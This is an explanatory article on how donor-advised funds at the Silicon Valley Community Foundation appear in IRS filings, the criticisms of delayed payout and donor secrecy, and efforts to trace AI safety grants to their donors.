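# Donor-advised funds at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation: transparency criticisms and the tracing of AI safety funding

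## What is a donor-advised fund, and what do public records show about it?

A donor-advised fund (DAF) is an account at a public charity. A donor gives money or property to the charity, takes a tax deduction straight away, and later recommends grants from the account to other charities. The charity, known as the sponsor, legally owns everything in the account. The person entitled to recommend grants, usually the donor, is known as the adviser.

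The Silicon Valley Community Foundation (SVCF) of Mountain View, California, is one such sponsor. Two older local charities, the Peninsula Community Foundation and Community Foundation Silicon Valley, merged to create it in 2006, and it opened in January 2007, according to the Hewlett Foundation's grant page *Silicon Valley Community Foundation*. SVCF reported total assets of $14.5 billion at the end of 2021 and $10.4 billion at the end of 2023, according to the tax returns on ProPublica's *Silicon Valley Community Foundation*. Its assets rose to $12.3 billion by the end of 2024, and it made 3,576 grants worth $3.2 billion that year, according to Grantable's *Silicon Valley Community Foundation*, a profile that draws on the same filings.

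Some donors give through accounts at SVCF to fund AI safety work, meaning research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Anyone who looks up an AI safety charity's funders in public filings may therefore find SVCF listed instead of an individual donor. The hypothetical gift below shows why.

### One gift, step by step

Suppose that in 2023 the founder of a software company gives the Silicon Valley Community Foundation (SVCF) shares worth $10 million. SVCF then owns the shares, and the founder cannot get them back. SVCF's brochure, *A Guide to Donor Advised Funds*, describes the contribution as irrevocable. The founder claims the tax deduction for 2023, even though no working charity has received anything yet. If the shares have risen in value, the founder also avoids the capital gains tax due on a sale, which the San Diego Foundation's *What Is a Donor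 Advised Fund* lists as a reason to give this way.

SVCF can now sell the shares and invest the proceeds. If the account holds $5 million or more, the founder can recommend an outside investment manager, according to Pipeline Road (2026), a directory with an entry on SVCF's investments. SVCF still owns the money that the manager invests.

In 2024 the founder recommends a grant of $500,000 to an American AI safety charity. SVCF decides whether to make the grant. If it agrees, it pays the charity out of its own assets. The founder gets no second deduction because he or she already took one for the whole $10 million. About $9.5 million stays in the account, give or take investment returns, and there is no deadline for spending it.

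The definition used by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, includes this split between owning and advising. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule D (Form 990)* (2024) defines a donor-advised fund as a separately labeled account of a donor's contributions that the sponsor owns and controls, and over which the donor "has or reasonably expects to have advisory privileges". The donor has no legal right to a grant, only an expectation that SVCF will listen. That expectation is fairly safe, because a sponsor that often turned down lawful recommendations would soon run short of donors. People therefore tend to describe the grants as the donors' own. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Where Tech, Politics and Giving Meet* (2024) says SVCF's donors gave out nearly $4.6 billion in 2023, though the money legally belonged to SVCF.

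### The same gift in the public filings

SVCF must file a return called Form 990 every year, which the public may generally inspect, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990* (2025). Most of the useful detail is in lettered schedules at the back, several of which cover the founder's money.

The gift itself would belong on Schedule B, the list of a charity's large contributors. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024) ordinarily require a charity to list the name, address and amount given for everyone who gave $5,000 or more during the year. Charities that pass a test of broad public support (roughly a third of their income) may use a higher threshold, listing only contributors who gave more than 2 percent of the year's total contributions.

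That is a very high threshold for a charity of SVCF's size. SVCF took in $1.24 billion in contributions in 2023, and 2 percent of that is about $24.9 million. If SVCF uses the rule, the founder's $10 million does not appear on its Schedule B, even in the copy that goes to the IRS. Judging by the contribution totals on ProPublica, it would not have appeared in any other year back to 2013 either, since the lowest threshold in that period was $20.6 million, in 2015. The threshold rose to roughly $62 million in 2024, when Impala's *Silicon Valley Community Foundation*, another profile compiled from SVCF's filings, shows contributions making up 63 percent of its $4.9 billion in revenue.

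A founder who gave $100 million in 2023 would have exceeded the reporting threshold, so SVCF would have had to name the founder to the IRS, but not to the public. According to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*, regulations do not require a public charity to disclose contributors' names and addresses. The public copy does include the amount and a description of any property, unless these details clearly identify the giver. A large block of shares in a company with one well-known founder might well do that. The IRS also warns charities against attaching Schedule B to the copies of their returns they send to states that have not asked for it, because a state might publish it by mistake.

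As is usual, SVCF prepares a version of its return for the public. The first page of its return for 2013, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (Silicon Valley Community Foundation, 2015), is marked "PUBLIC DISCLOSURE COPY".

Once the money is inside SVCF, the foundation reports it on Schedule D, which covers a sponsor's donor-advised funds as a group. SVCF gives the number of funds it holds, the total contributed to them during the year, the total granted from them, and their combined value at year's end. According to the Council on Foundations' *Tax Reporting for Organizations that Hold Donor-Advised Funds*, it also reports whether it has told donors and advisers in writing about the status of the assets. Schedule D has no line for individual accounts. The founder's $10 million is included in the contributions total and the $500,000 in the grants total, so a reader cannot tell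 whether this account paid out 5 percent of its value, all of it, or nothing. The grants total should also be read with care, because the IRS tells sponsors to include transfers within the organisation as well as grants to outside charities.

The grant to the AI safety charity is much easier to find. SVCF must report it on Schedule I, which covers grants to recipients in the United States. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule I (Form 990)* (2024) require SVCF to list every organisation to which it gave more than $5,000 that year, with each recipient's full legal name, address and tax number, and the amount and purpose of the grant. So the public can learn that SVCF paid this charity $500,000 in 2024. Under the instructions, the stated purpose can be just "general support".

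Schedule I has no column for the account or the adviser, and SVCF enters one total per recipient. If a second adviser recommended $200,000 for the same charity in the same year, SVCF would enter $700,000, and outsiders could not tell that the figure combined two advisers' grants or how much each had recommended. Grants that SVCF makes on its own initiative appear on the schedule in the same form, so an entry does not prove that a donor-advised fund was involved. A sponsor that uses accrual accounting and promises a grant over several years reports the present value of the whole promise in the first year, which may match none of the payments the charity later announces. The IRS is revising the schedule's instructions, but the July 2026 draft, *Instructions for Schedule I (Form 990)* (2026), keeps both the $5,000 threshold and the single total per recipient.

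The last record is the charity's Schedule B. The charity lists SVCF as the contributor, because the $500,000 came from SVCF's assets and the IRS counts tax-exempt organisations as contributors. If the charity uses the 2 percent rule, it lists SVCF only when its contributions for the year total less than $25 million. The public copy again leaves out the name and keeps the amount. A reader could match the unnamed $500,000 on the charity's return with the $500,000 on SVCF's Schedule I, but the match would only lead back to SVCF.

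These forms report the money SVCF received separately from the money it paid out, and no schedule links a contributor to a grant. Even a reader with the IRS's unredacted copies, which include the names withheld from the public, would have to ask SVCF which account the $500,000 came from.

### When the recipient is abroad

Public records show less about grants to the many charities that work outside the United States. Suppose the founder had recommended a $500,000 grant to a British AI safety charity. SVCF would then report the grant on Schedule F, which covers foreign activities. The form has a column for the recipient's name, but the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule F (Form 990)* (2023) tell filers to leave it empty. SVCF would enter a region ("Europe (Including Iceland and Greenland)"), a purpose, the amount and the manner of payment.

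The rule also applies to some American recipients. If SVCF pays a US charity to pass money to a designated foreign organisation, it must report the grant on Schedule F rather than Schedule I, and neither organisation's name appears.

The IRS adopted this approach when it redesigned Form 990 for the 2008 tax year. The IRS's *Schedule F, Statement of Activities Outside the United States* (2007) explains that publishing the names of foreign grantees raised safety and security concerns, and that the IRS had no legal authority to collect the names and withhold them from the public. It chose not to collect them, and expected to continue that way until it had the authority. An August 2024 draft of the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule F (Form 990)* (2024) repeats the instruction to leave the column blank. In the current form, the IRS's *Statement of Activities Outside the United States* (2024), the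 labels for electronic filing include fields for region, purpose and amount but none for a foreign grantee's name, so databases built on electronic returns do not contain these names.

### Anonymous to whom?

Gifts through donor-advised funds are anonymous to one audience but may not be to others, though people often simply call them anonymous. The Milken Institute, for example, describes the sponsor's pooled reporting as allowing "confidential, anonymous giving if desired". Four audiences matter here, and the founder's position differs with each.

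| Audience | The founder's $10 million gift to SVCF | The founder's part in the $500,000 grant |
|---|---|---|
| SVCF (the sponsor) | Knows | Knows |
| IRS | Can learn of it from the founder's own tax return; from SVCF's Schedule B only if the gift is above the threshold | Receives no routine form that connects the founder with the grant |
| The AI safety charity (the recipient) | Receives no notice of it | Knows if the founder lets SVCF pass on the name |
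| The public | Sees only totals | Sees SVCF's name and the amount |

A sponsor such as SVCF almost always knows who founded a fund, because it needs to know whose recommendations to take. A charity may write "anonymous" in place of a donor's name on Schedule B only if it does not know who the donor is, so it may not leave the name off the IRS's copy just because the donor wants privacy.

The founder can choose whether the charity receiving a grant learns who recommended it. DonorsTrust, another sponsor, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that an adviser can have a grant arrive as a gift from someone who wishes to remain anonymous. It also promises never to publish its donors' names. The two protections are separate, so a founder could discuss a grant at length with the charity's director and still not appear in any public filing. A charity that lists SVCF as a donor may know exactly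 whose money it has, or may know no more than the readers of that list, and the tax forms don't show which.

### The same gift through a private foundation

The founder could have put the $10 million into a private foundation, a charity usually funded by one person, family or company. The foundation would own the money, much as SVCF does, but the founder could sit on its board and vote on its grants. An adviser at SVCF can only recommend grants.

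The public would see far more if the founder had used a private foundation. A private foundation files a different return, Form 990-PF, and its Schedule B is open to public inspection, including contributors' names. It also cannot use the 2 percent rule, so it must list everyone who gave $5,000 or more. The return lists its grants by recipient as well. The foundation's 2023 return would show the founder's $10 million contribution, and its 2024 return would show the $500,000 grant to the AI safety charity.

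A private foundation also has to spend about 5 percent of its assets each year, a rate the Boston Foundation's *2025 Financial Overview* (2025) cites as a yardstick for its own donor-advised funds. On $10 million, that is about $500,000, so the grant in the example would roughly meet one year's requirement. The account at SVCF has no such minimum, which is why critics complain that money sits idle in these accounts.

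A foundation may also give to a donor-advised fund, in which case its return will list SVCF as the recipient. From such returns, Grantable has counted 91 grantmakers that gave SVCF a combined $1.3 billion between 2022 and 2025, including the Biome Global Foundation with $76.1 million and the k18n Foundation with $59.9 million. The returns therefore identify the source of some of SVCF's money, but they do not show where it went next. The largest giver was National Philanthropic Trust, with $925.6 million. It also sponsors donor-advised funds and, like SVCF, need not publish its donors' names.

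## What do critics say about SVCF, and how is the criticism answered?

Critics make two complaints about donor-advised funds at SVCF. The first, which they call warehousing, is that money reaches working charities late or never, although the donor has already taken the tax deduction. The second is that the public cannot see which donor is behind which grant. The complaints need different evidence because either problem can occur without the other. For example, a donor who announces a gift publicly may still leave it invested for twenty years.

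### Money that waits

In its 2018 report *Warehousing Wealth*, the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank, criticized donor-advised funds for delaying charitable spending. It reported that contributions to the funds rose by 66 percent between 2012 and 2016, to $23 billion a year, while overall individual giving grew by 15 percent. Sponsors face no deadline for paying the money out, and where a financial company has set up the sponsor, the company's fund managers and advisers earn more the longer the money stays. The institute concluded that the public pays for the tax deduction immediately but waits for the benefit, and that the delay itself does harm.

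The growth figures are weaker evidence than the institute suggests, because they don't show what donors would otherwise have done with the money. A donor who put $10 million into SVCF took money away from working charities only if they would otherwise have given it to one, such as a food bank, rather than putting it into a private foundation or keeping it.

*Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) updated the institute's figures. It reported that by 2025, four large national sponsors (Fidelity Charitable, National Philanthropic Trust, Vanguard Charitable and DAFgiving360, formerly Schwab Charitable) held an average of $6.84 for every $1 they paid out in grants. SVCF was not one of the four. At the end of 2024, it held about $3.84 for every $1 it paid out, counting all its assets.

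A ratio of $6.84 to $1 equals a payout of roughly 15 percent a year. Collins and colleagues also found that the median payout among the 144 private foundations with endowments above $1 billion was 5.1 percent in 2024, barely over the legal minimum. So the sponsors that the institute criticises pay out at nearly three times that rate.

Donors may also have ordinary reasons to wait before choosing charities. Ivanova (2023), in *Ultrawealthy charities that are helping no one and report nothing*, cites a Stanford Law School article about a hypothetical founder who sells a company for millions and wants to commit the money to charity that year, but hasn't yet had time to choose the charities. Without a donor-advised fund, she might commit nothing. The tax scholars Roger Colinvaux and Ray Madoff, whom Ivanova also quotes, answer that such a donor is never under pressure to pass the money on to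 charities.

### SVCF's replies, and what an average can hide

In the 2024 interview that The Chronicle of Philanthropy carried, SVCF's chief executive, Nicole Taylor, said, "We're not sitting on our assets," and directed the criticism at private foundations instead. In another interview, which the Institute for Policy Studies has discussed, she said that SVCF gives out 15 to 20 percent of its assets a year, while the law requires private foundations to give out 5 percent. The interviewer, Martha Ross of the Bay Area News Group, asked why 20 percent should count as a lot and why SVCF did not give out 80 or 100 percent.

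Another problem with the comparison is that the 5 percent rule applies to each private foundation separately, while Taylor's figure is an average over more than a thousand accounts. Suppose a sponsor holds ten accounts of $10 million each, and two of them pay out $8 million apiece while the other eight pay nothing. The sponsor has paid out $16 million of $100 million, or 16 percent, which is within Taylor's range. If the accounts had been private foundations, eight would have missed their minimum. And if one of the two active accounts sent its $8 million to another sponsor, working charities would have received only 8 percent. The institute's reply to Taylor concerns such transfers.

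SVCF appears to have a much smaller share of idle accounts than this example. Greg Avis, its interim head in 2018, said that 71 percent of its funds had recommended grants in the past year. SVCF had 1,184 donor-advised funds at the end of 2018, so his figure would leave about 340, or 29 percent, without a recommendation, compared with eight in ten in the example. However, a fund counts as active if it recommends a single grant of any size.

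InfluenceWatch, a conservative website hostile to many of the causes SVCF's donors support, says SVCF reported in 2019 that 100 of its more than 1,200 accounts had made no grant in four years. SVCF now moves an account's money into its community endowment if the donor recommends no grants for two years, according to a press release from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation (2024). If SVCF had strictly enforced that rule, no account would have been idle for four years, so in 2019 it either had a looser rule or made exceptions. A donor can also satisfy the current rule with one small grant every two years, whatever the size of the account.

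Research on other sponsors suggests that idle accounts are common. A study of donor-advised funds in Michigan found that 35 percent distributed nothing in 2020 and another 22 percent distributed less than 5 percent of their assets, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *At Least $1 Billion Has Been Shuttled From One Commercial Donor-Advised Fund* (2021). More than half of the accounts fell below the 5 percent rate that private foundations must meet. But a donor who gives every second year will look idle half the time in single-year data. The study also counted accounts rather than dollars.

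That last point matters for Taylor's defence, because she says SVCF's largest accounts are its most active, and that people are worrying about "a $25,000 DAF that gives out $5,000 grants every year". The Silicon Valley Community Foundation's *Schedule D (Form 990)* (2019) reports $7.05 billion in those 1,184 funds, an average of about $6 million each, which is much more than in Taylor's example. According to InfluenceWatch, ten donors supplied three quarters of SVCF's contributions in 2018, so a few very large accounts probably pull the average up, and most accounts may well be small. If Taylor is right, SVCF could have hundreds of idle accounts that together hold very little money. Nobody outside SVCF can check this from the totals it publishes.

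### SVCF's payout rate from 2022 to 2024

SVCF's payout rate depends on the choice of denominator. The simplest method divides the year's grants by the assets held at the start of the year. The Chronicle of Philanthropy has used another method, which the IRS developed. The Chronicle's *Donor-Advised Fund Payout Numbers Don't Add Up* explains that this method divides the grants by the sum of the grants and the assets left at year's end. This allows for money that arrives and leaves within the same year, and the rate can never exceed 100 percent.

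| Year | Grants | Assets at start | Assets at end | Grants ÷ starting assets | Grants ÷ (grants + ending assets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about $4.15 billion | $14.51 billion | $10.98 billion | 29% | 27% |
| 2023 | $5.08 billion | $10.98 billion | $10.36 billion | 46% | 33% |
| 2024 | $3.2 billion | $10.36 billion | $12.30 billion | 31% | 21% |

The asset figures cover all of SVCF's assets, including its endowment and other money outside donor-advised funds. They come from tax returns on ProPublica, except the 2024 figure, which comes from Grantable. The 2023 grants figure comes from GrantWatch, a database of tax returns, and the 2024 grants figure from Grantable. The 2022 grants figure is estimated as 98 percent of that year's $4.24 billion in expenses, because grants made up 98 percent of expenses in 2024, according to Impala.

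By either method, SVCF paid out more in these years than Taylor claimed. The 2022 rate is the least certain. The Associated Press interview with Taylor gives that year's grants as only $2.6 billion, which would be 18 percent of starting assets, and the totals on the return do not explain the gap. The 2023 figure may include grants promised but not yet paid. SVCF's liabilities rose from $0.88 billion to $2.10 billion that year, as they would if it had recorded some multi-year grants in full at the start. SVCF's preliminary count for 2023 was lower, at $4.58 billion.

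A payout rate can also jump when giving hardly changes. SVCF granted $1.83 billion in 2017 and $1.89 billion in 2018, but its grants rose from 15 percent of year-end assets to 24 percent, mainly because the assets shrank. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Silicon Valley Community Foundation Assets Plunge*, SVCF blamed the fall in assets "entirely" on a change in how it counted cryptocurrency, which it had begun to value on the day of the gift instead of at year's end. The market value of the cryptocurrency had also fallen, from $4.5 billion to $815 million.

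The 2018 Schedule D shows $1.84 billion in grants from donor-advised funds alone, which is 26 percent of the funds' year-end assets, or 21 percent by the IRS method.

### Transfers from one sponsor to another

All these rates count a payment to another sponsor as a grant. In 2017 SVCF's largest grant, $553,432,667, went to Fidelity Charitable, according to InfluenceWatch, which cites SVCF's tax return. That was 30 percent of the money SVCF granted that year. Without it, SVCF's payout falls from 15 to 10 percent of year-end assets.

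The Institute for Policy Studies found that transfers to Fidelity and Schwab averaged 22 percent of SVCF's grants from 2017 to 2021 and peaked at 32 percent, so 2017 was not an exception. Excluding that average share of grants would lower Taylor's range from 15 to 20 percent to roughly 12 to 16 percent. It would also lower the 2024 rate in the table from 31 percent to 24 percent, though SVCF may have transferred a larger or smaller share that year.

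Nationally, sponsors sent one another $7.5 billion in 2024, nearly 12 percent of all grants from donor-advised funds, according to the Institute for Policy Studies' *DAF-to-DAF Giving Reached $7 Billion in 2024*. The institute counted only transfers between organisations that each made at least 80 percent of their grants from donor-advised funds, but it acknowledges that some of the money may have gone to the receiving sponsor's other programmes.

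Charities can still receive money after it moves from one sponsor to another. Fidelity Charitable told Financial Planning that donors move accounts for reasons such as changing financial advisers, and that its accounts give generously even excluding transfers. The $553 million could have reached working charities within weeks of arriving at Fidelity. If so, both sponsors would have reported it as grants, and anyone adding up the sector's giving would have counted it twice.

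Transfers also make donors harder to trace. If a donor moves an account from SVCF to Fidelity and then recommends a grant to an AI safety charity, the grant comes from Fidelity. SVCF's return lists a payment to Fidelity, and Fidelity's return lists a payment to the charity among many thousands of others. Nothing connects the two entries, so a researcher who starts from the charity has no reason to look at SVCF.

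Flannery adds in *DAFs Gave $17 Billion… to Other DAFs* that some donors move money in order to drop their names from later grants. This motive is plausible, but she does not estimate how many donors have it.

### Who gave what

Press criticism of SVCF sharpened in 2017 and 2018. In 2017, Marc Gunther reported in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that charities near SVCF's offices felt neglected while its donors gave elsewhere. Emmett Carson, SVCF's chief executive at the time, replied that SVCF existed to support community as its donors defined it, and asked whether it should have ignored Ebola until the disease reached San Mateo.

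Gunther also found that SVCF itself decided where little of its money went. Of the $1.3 billion it granted in 2016, only $19.2 million, less than 2 percent, came from its own community endowment. When he asked Carson how much influence he had over the rest, Carson compared donors to children, whom parents control less and less once they can talk. SVCF's name on a grant is therefore very weak evidence that SVCF itself wants to support the recipient.

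Alan Cantor, a consultant to charities, called SVCF a "black box" in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Growth or Mission?* (2018). He cited a $5.3 billion rise in its assets during 2017, which SVCF would not explain. A private foundation would have had to list its investments. Observers guessed that SVCF held a great deal of Facebook stock. SVCF later said that it held $4.5 billion in cryptocurrency at the end of 2017, which suggests that much of the growth came from cryptocurrency and that the observers were wrong.

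SVCF had already tried to answer its critics by publishing more about its grants. In June 2016 it released a searchable online catalogue of $479.7 million in grants from the previous year, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundation Posts Donor-Advised-Fund Data to Quell Criticism* (2016). Users could sort the grants by cause, recipient, location and type of fund. The fund type was new information, because the tax return mixes donor-advised grants with SVCF's own. The catalogue covered 58 percent of the $823 million that SVCF granted in 2015. It left out employee matching funds and the foundation's supporting organisations, which resemble private foundations.

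The catalogue did not show which fund had made each grant. Cantor complained about this and about the lack of any count of inactive funds. Carson answered that critics had yet to produce an example of abuse and should "put up or shut up". But Cantor was asking for the records that outsiders would need to look for abuse. It is unclear whether the catalogue still exists.

Other critics worry about political influence. Ivanova reports the institute's view that donor-advised funds are a form of "dark money" that lets donors support political causes and even hate groups without the public knowing. Flannery and Mittendorf (2025) describe the general problem more soberly in *Are Donor-Advised Funds Facilitating Opaque Giving to Politically Engaged Charities?*, writing that there is plenty of information about money going into the funds but relatively little about what it ends up supporting. The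 institute goes too far when it says that donors can be completely anonymous even to the IRS, because the IRS receives the names of a sponsor's largest contributors.

### The case for privacy

In its guide for donors, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation offers to keep everything anonymous if they wish. People have legitimate reasons to accept. Known donors attract requests for money, and their relatives may too. Some religious traditions encourage giving in secret. Donors to unpopular causes may be harassed, or punished by a hostile government.

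The US Supreme Court has taken that last danger seriously. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) it stopped Alabama from forcing a civil rights organisation to hand over its membership list. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) it struck down California's requirement that charities give the state the donor names on their Schedule B.

Some of the institute's own work supports the case for donor privacy. Collins and colleagues write that the president is using the government against his perceived enemies and that charities face growing legal and political attacks. In *Gilded Giving 2026*, a talk on the report, DeVaan (2026) says that Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan moved their public giving away from causes associated with liberals after conspiracy theorists attacked Zuckerberg's grants for the 2020 election. If publicity can change how one of the richest couples in the world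 gives, it can presumably frighten smaller donors too.

However, a very large donor can change public policy, partly at public expense. Collins and colleagues estimate the public subsidy at up to 73 cents for each dollar an ultra-wealthy American gives. The privacy argument is much weaker for a billionaire who funds much of a policy field than for a person of modest means who supports a despised cause.

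Many donors who use these accounts are not trying to hide, either. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why Your DAF Donor May Not Be Anonymous After All* (2024) describes a couple who give about 60 percent of their donations through a community foundation and would like to hear from the charities they support, but the charities seem to assume the couple want to be left alone. A donor's name may be missing from the public record only because of how the tax forms are designed.

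### Proposed reforms, and the law in late 2026

The proposals in *Warehousing Wealth* mainly aim to get donations to charities sooner. The institute wanted sponsors to distribute each donation within three years, and donors to wait for their deduction until the money reached a working charity. In the earlier example, SVCF would have had to distribute the founder's remaining $9.5 million by 2026, and the founder could so far have deducted only the $500,000 grant. The institute also proposed a required payout rate and a ban on gifts between private foundations and donor-advised funds.

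A required payout rate would do little if it applied to SVCF as a whole, because the foundation already pays out far more than 5 percent. It would have to apply to each account to affect the idle ones.

A sponsor could publish each account's balance and grants under a number, without the donor's name. This would show how many accounts hold money without paying it out, which would settle much of the argument about delay while protecting most donors' privacy. It would do less about secrecy, although readers could see which grants came from the same account. California's Assembly Bill 1712 would have done part of this by making sponsors disclose how often accounts held money without paying it out. SVCF opposed the bill, according to InfluenceWatch, and the nonprofit association CalNonprofits supported it. The bill was awaiting a vote on the Assembly floor in early 2020 and did not become law.

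Robert Foster's *The Case for Ranking Donor-Advised Funds* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, August 2026) proposes publicly ranking sponsors by the share of assets they deploy, so that they compete to give money away. This would need no legislation, but it would need firm rules about what to count, because SVCF's 2023 rate is 33 or 46 percent depending on the formula, and a sponsor could raise its rank by sending money to other sponsors.

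The main attempt at reform in Congress was the ACE Act, a bill to move money out of donor-advised funds faster. Kathleen Enright, who leads the Council on Foundations, said in *Major Philanthropy Sector Groups Are Dragging Their Feet* that it would add cost and complexity and might slow giving. Congress did not pass it. Federal law still sets no minimum payout for donor-advised funds, and sponsors report only totals on the IRS's *Schedule D (Form 990)* (2023). The Institute for Policy Studies does not expect this to change soon. Its *Prospects for Increased Foundation Payout in 2026* blames the charity lobby and the partisan use of the IRS, and Collins and colleagues call structural reform "a pipe dream" under the current federal government.

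## How far can AI safety money that passed through SVCF be traced?

SVCF's tax returns do not show which account each grant came from, so anyone looking for a donor's name has to rely on documents that others publish. Some funders list their grants, some charities name their supporters, and some organisations that give to SVCF state the money's purpose in their own returns.

### How a trace works

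A researcher can start with Schedule I of SVCF's tax return, which shows the total SVCF paid a recipient in a year. They can then look for the same recipient, amount and year in a funder's published list of grants, and finally check what the recipient discloses about its supporters.

A match is confirmed if a document from the giver or the recipient links the money to a particular donor or account. It is likely if no document makes that link but the recipient, amount and year agree and no other candidate fits equally well. Otherwise the source is unknown. Because SVCF reports one total per recipient, a published grant is often only part of the figure on Schedule I.

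One of the most useful lists comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which collects applications and has independent assessors advise donors, chiefly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, on which grants to make. It has a donor-advised fund at SVCF under its own name, but it sometimes uses other donor-advised funds, and a related company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, handles some of the grants.

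The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list has separate columns for the source of the money, the organisation it is meant for, and the "receiving charity", which is the legal recipient and the name to search for in tax filings. In early 2020, for example, the fund recommended $290,000 for the online forum LessWrong, with the Center for Applied Rationality as receiving charity, so a search for LessWrong on Schedule I would miss that grant.

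The list gives the fund's own donor-advised fund as the source for 32 recommendations from 2019 and 2020, worth about $2.9 million. These are the entries most likely to be confirmed in SVCF's returns. Later entries name a donor, usually Tallinn, but not the sponsor that paid. The list also records recommendations rather than payments, and since 2025 some of the amounts have been matching pledges, which depend on the recipient raising money elsewhere.

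### The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a charity that supports university research on threats to humanity's survival. SVCF gave it $12,939,870 from 2020 to 2024, about two thirds of all the grants recorded in Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a profile compiled from tax returns. The stated purpose was "Public Safety" every year.

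The yearly figures do not fit the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which otherwise looks like the obvious source. The fund has an account at SVCF and started in 2019 with about $2 million from BERI. Andrew Critch co-founded BERI and set up the fund. The fund's list also includes about $4.6 million in recommendations from 2020 to 2024 with BERI as the receiving charity.

| Year | SVCF's grants to BERI | Recommendations naming BERI | Founders Pledge's grants to BERI |
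|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $750,200 | $267,000 | $20,000 |
| 2021 | $703,000 | $1,647,000 | $1,596,000 |
| 2022 | $5,165,300 | $328,000 | $318,000 |
| 2023 | $4,807,310 | $1,960,000 | $881,000 |
| 2024 | $1,514,060 | $411,000 | $371,000 |
| Total | $12,939,870 | $4,613,000 | $3,186,000 |

In 2021 the fund recommended more than twice what SVCF paid BERI, but in 2022 SVCF paid BERI almost sixteen times what the fund had recommended.

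The recommendations fit much better with grants from Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away. In 2020 Founders Pledge gave BERI $20,000 for its collaboration with a Cambridge research centre, matching one of Tallinn's entries in amount and purpose. In 2022 it gave $318,000 for two other collaborations, for which Tallinn lists $168,000 and $150,000. Its 2021 grant of $1,596,000 equals the total of Tallinn's 2021 entries for BERI plus a $247,000 entry from late 2020. Founders Pledge probably paid these recommendations, since the amounts match exactly and the purposes are similar in three consecutive years, but no document names it as the payer.

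The amounts stop matching in 2023, when Founders Pledge gave $881,000 for three projects and Tallinn's entries for the same projects total $1,250,000. Adding Founders Pledge's 2024 grant brings its total to $1,252,000, but this near match is weak evidence. The 2024 grant's stated purpose was only "fund charitable activities", and with this many entries, some combination will come close to almost any number.

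Much of Tallinn's money for BERI therefore seems to have bypassed SVCF. Apart from the recommendations that Founders Pledge appears to have paid from 2020 to 2022, the list has about $2.7 million that could have come through SVCF. The list doesn't give the fund's own account as the source of any of it, and some of it may have come through Founders Pledge too. At least $10.3 million of SVCF's grants to BERI has no counterpart on the list, so a funding map that credited Tallinn with all of those grants would have no support for about four fifths of the money.

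Other SVCF donors presumably recommended most of the rest. Open Philanthropy's records are an obvious next place to look, because its main funders' foundation, Good Ventures, gave BERI $237,000 in 2024 for a training programme in AI alignment research.

Even if every donor were identified, the map could be wrong about who used the money, because BERI also receives money for other groups' projects, as a fiscal sponsor does for projects that are not registered charities. Of the $4.6 million in recommendations, only $433,000 was for BERI's general support. The rest was for collaborations with university groups and separate projects, such as the Oxford China Policy Lab.

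### Encode's share of a $2.47 million grant

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI and other powerful technologies, gave SVCF $2,470,096 in 2024. FLI's return, reproduced in the tax-filing database Siviq, describes the grant as support for "sponsored projects". It lists four organisations (Encode, Tarbell, the Collective Intelligence Project and The Elders) and academic work on the effects of a nuclear war.

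Encode is an advocacy group that campaigns for AI regulation. FLI's return confirms that FLI sent money to SVCF that was intended for Encode, which SVCF's filings could not have shown. But the return gives one amount for all five purposes, and there is no evidence that FLI split the money equally. If it did, each share would be about $494,000.

SVCF's Schedule I for 2024 is the next place to look, but a search for "Encode" might find nothing even if SVCF passed the money on. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $50,000 for Encode that year, the receiving charity was the March On Foundation. When it recommended $516,000 in 2025, the recipient was Encode's own corporation. Similarly, the receiving charity for Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI, was the Players Philanthropy Fund in 2024, and Tarbell had its own corporation by 2025. The Elders, a group of former world leaders,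 is based in London, so SVCF would report a grant paid there on Schedule F, without the recipient's name.

FLI's support for Encode through SVCF is therefore confirmed as to purpose, but the amount is unknown.

#### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025, during its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and several other nonprofits that had criticised it, including The Midas Project, and asked about their funders and any links to Musk. Encode had filed a brief in December 2024 supporting Musk's attempt to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company.

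Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote on X in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had served him with a subpoena at home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. According to Calvin, OpenAI also wanted his private messages about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported. He denied that Musk funded Encode and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode's choice to get involved in Musk's case raised fair questions about who was funding the group and whether it was working with Musk. He also argued that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation.

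OpenAI could not have answered its question about Musk from public records. They show that FLI and Tallinn supported Encode, but they cannot rule out other donors, especially those who give through a sponsor such as SVCF. This partly justifies Kwon's request for funding information. It is a much weaker reason to ask for messages about a state bill, which would reveal little about who paid for Encode's work.

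### The Lightcone Foundation's $10 million

The Lightcone Foundation gave SVCF $10 million in 2022, according to its return on Siviq. It is separate from Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. It was founded in 2022 to support the Future of Life Foundation, which FLI also set up.

The Lightcone Foundation is linked to FLI by its board and its funding. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* lists all four of the foundation's 2022 board members, Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Mihaela Chita-Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, as officers or directors of FLI that year. The Lightcone Foundation reported $162,587,667 in contributions from related organisations, but the public copy of its return withholds the contributor's name. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, another profile based on tax returns, shows that FLI reported a grant of exactly that amount to establish the Lightcone Foundation,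 which FLI called "a related organization". FLI had to name the recipient of its grant, so its return identifies the contributor that the Lightcone Foundation's return leaves out.

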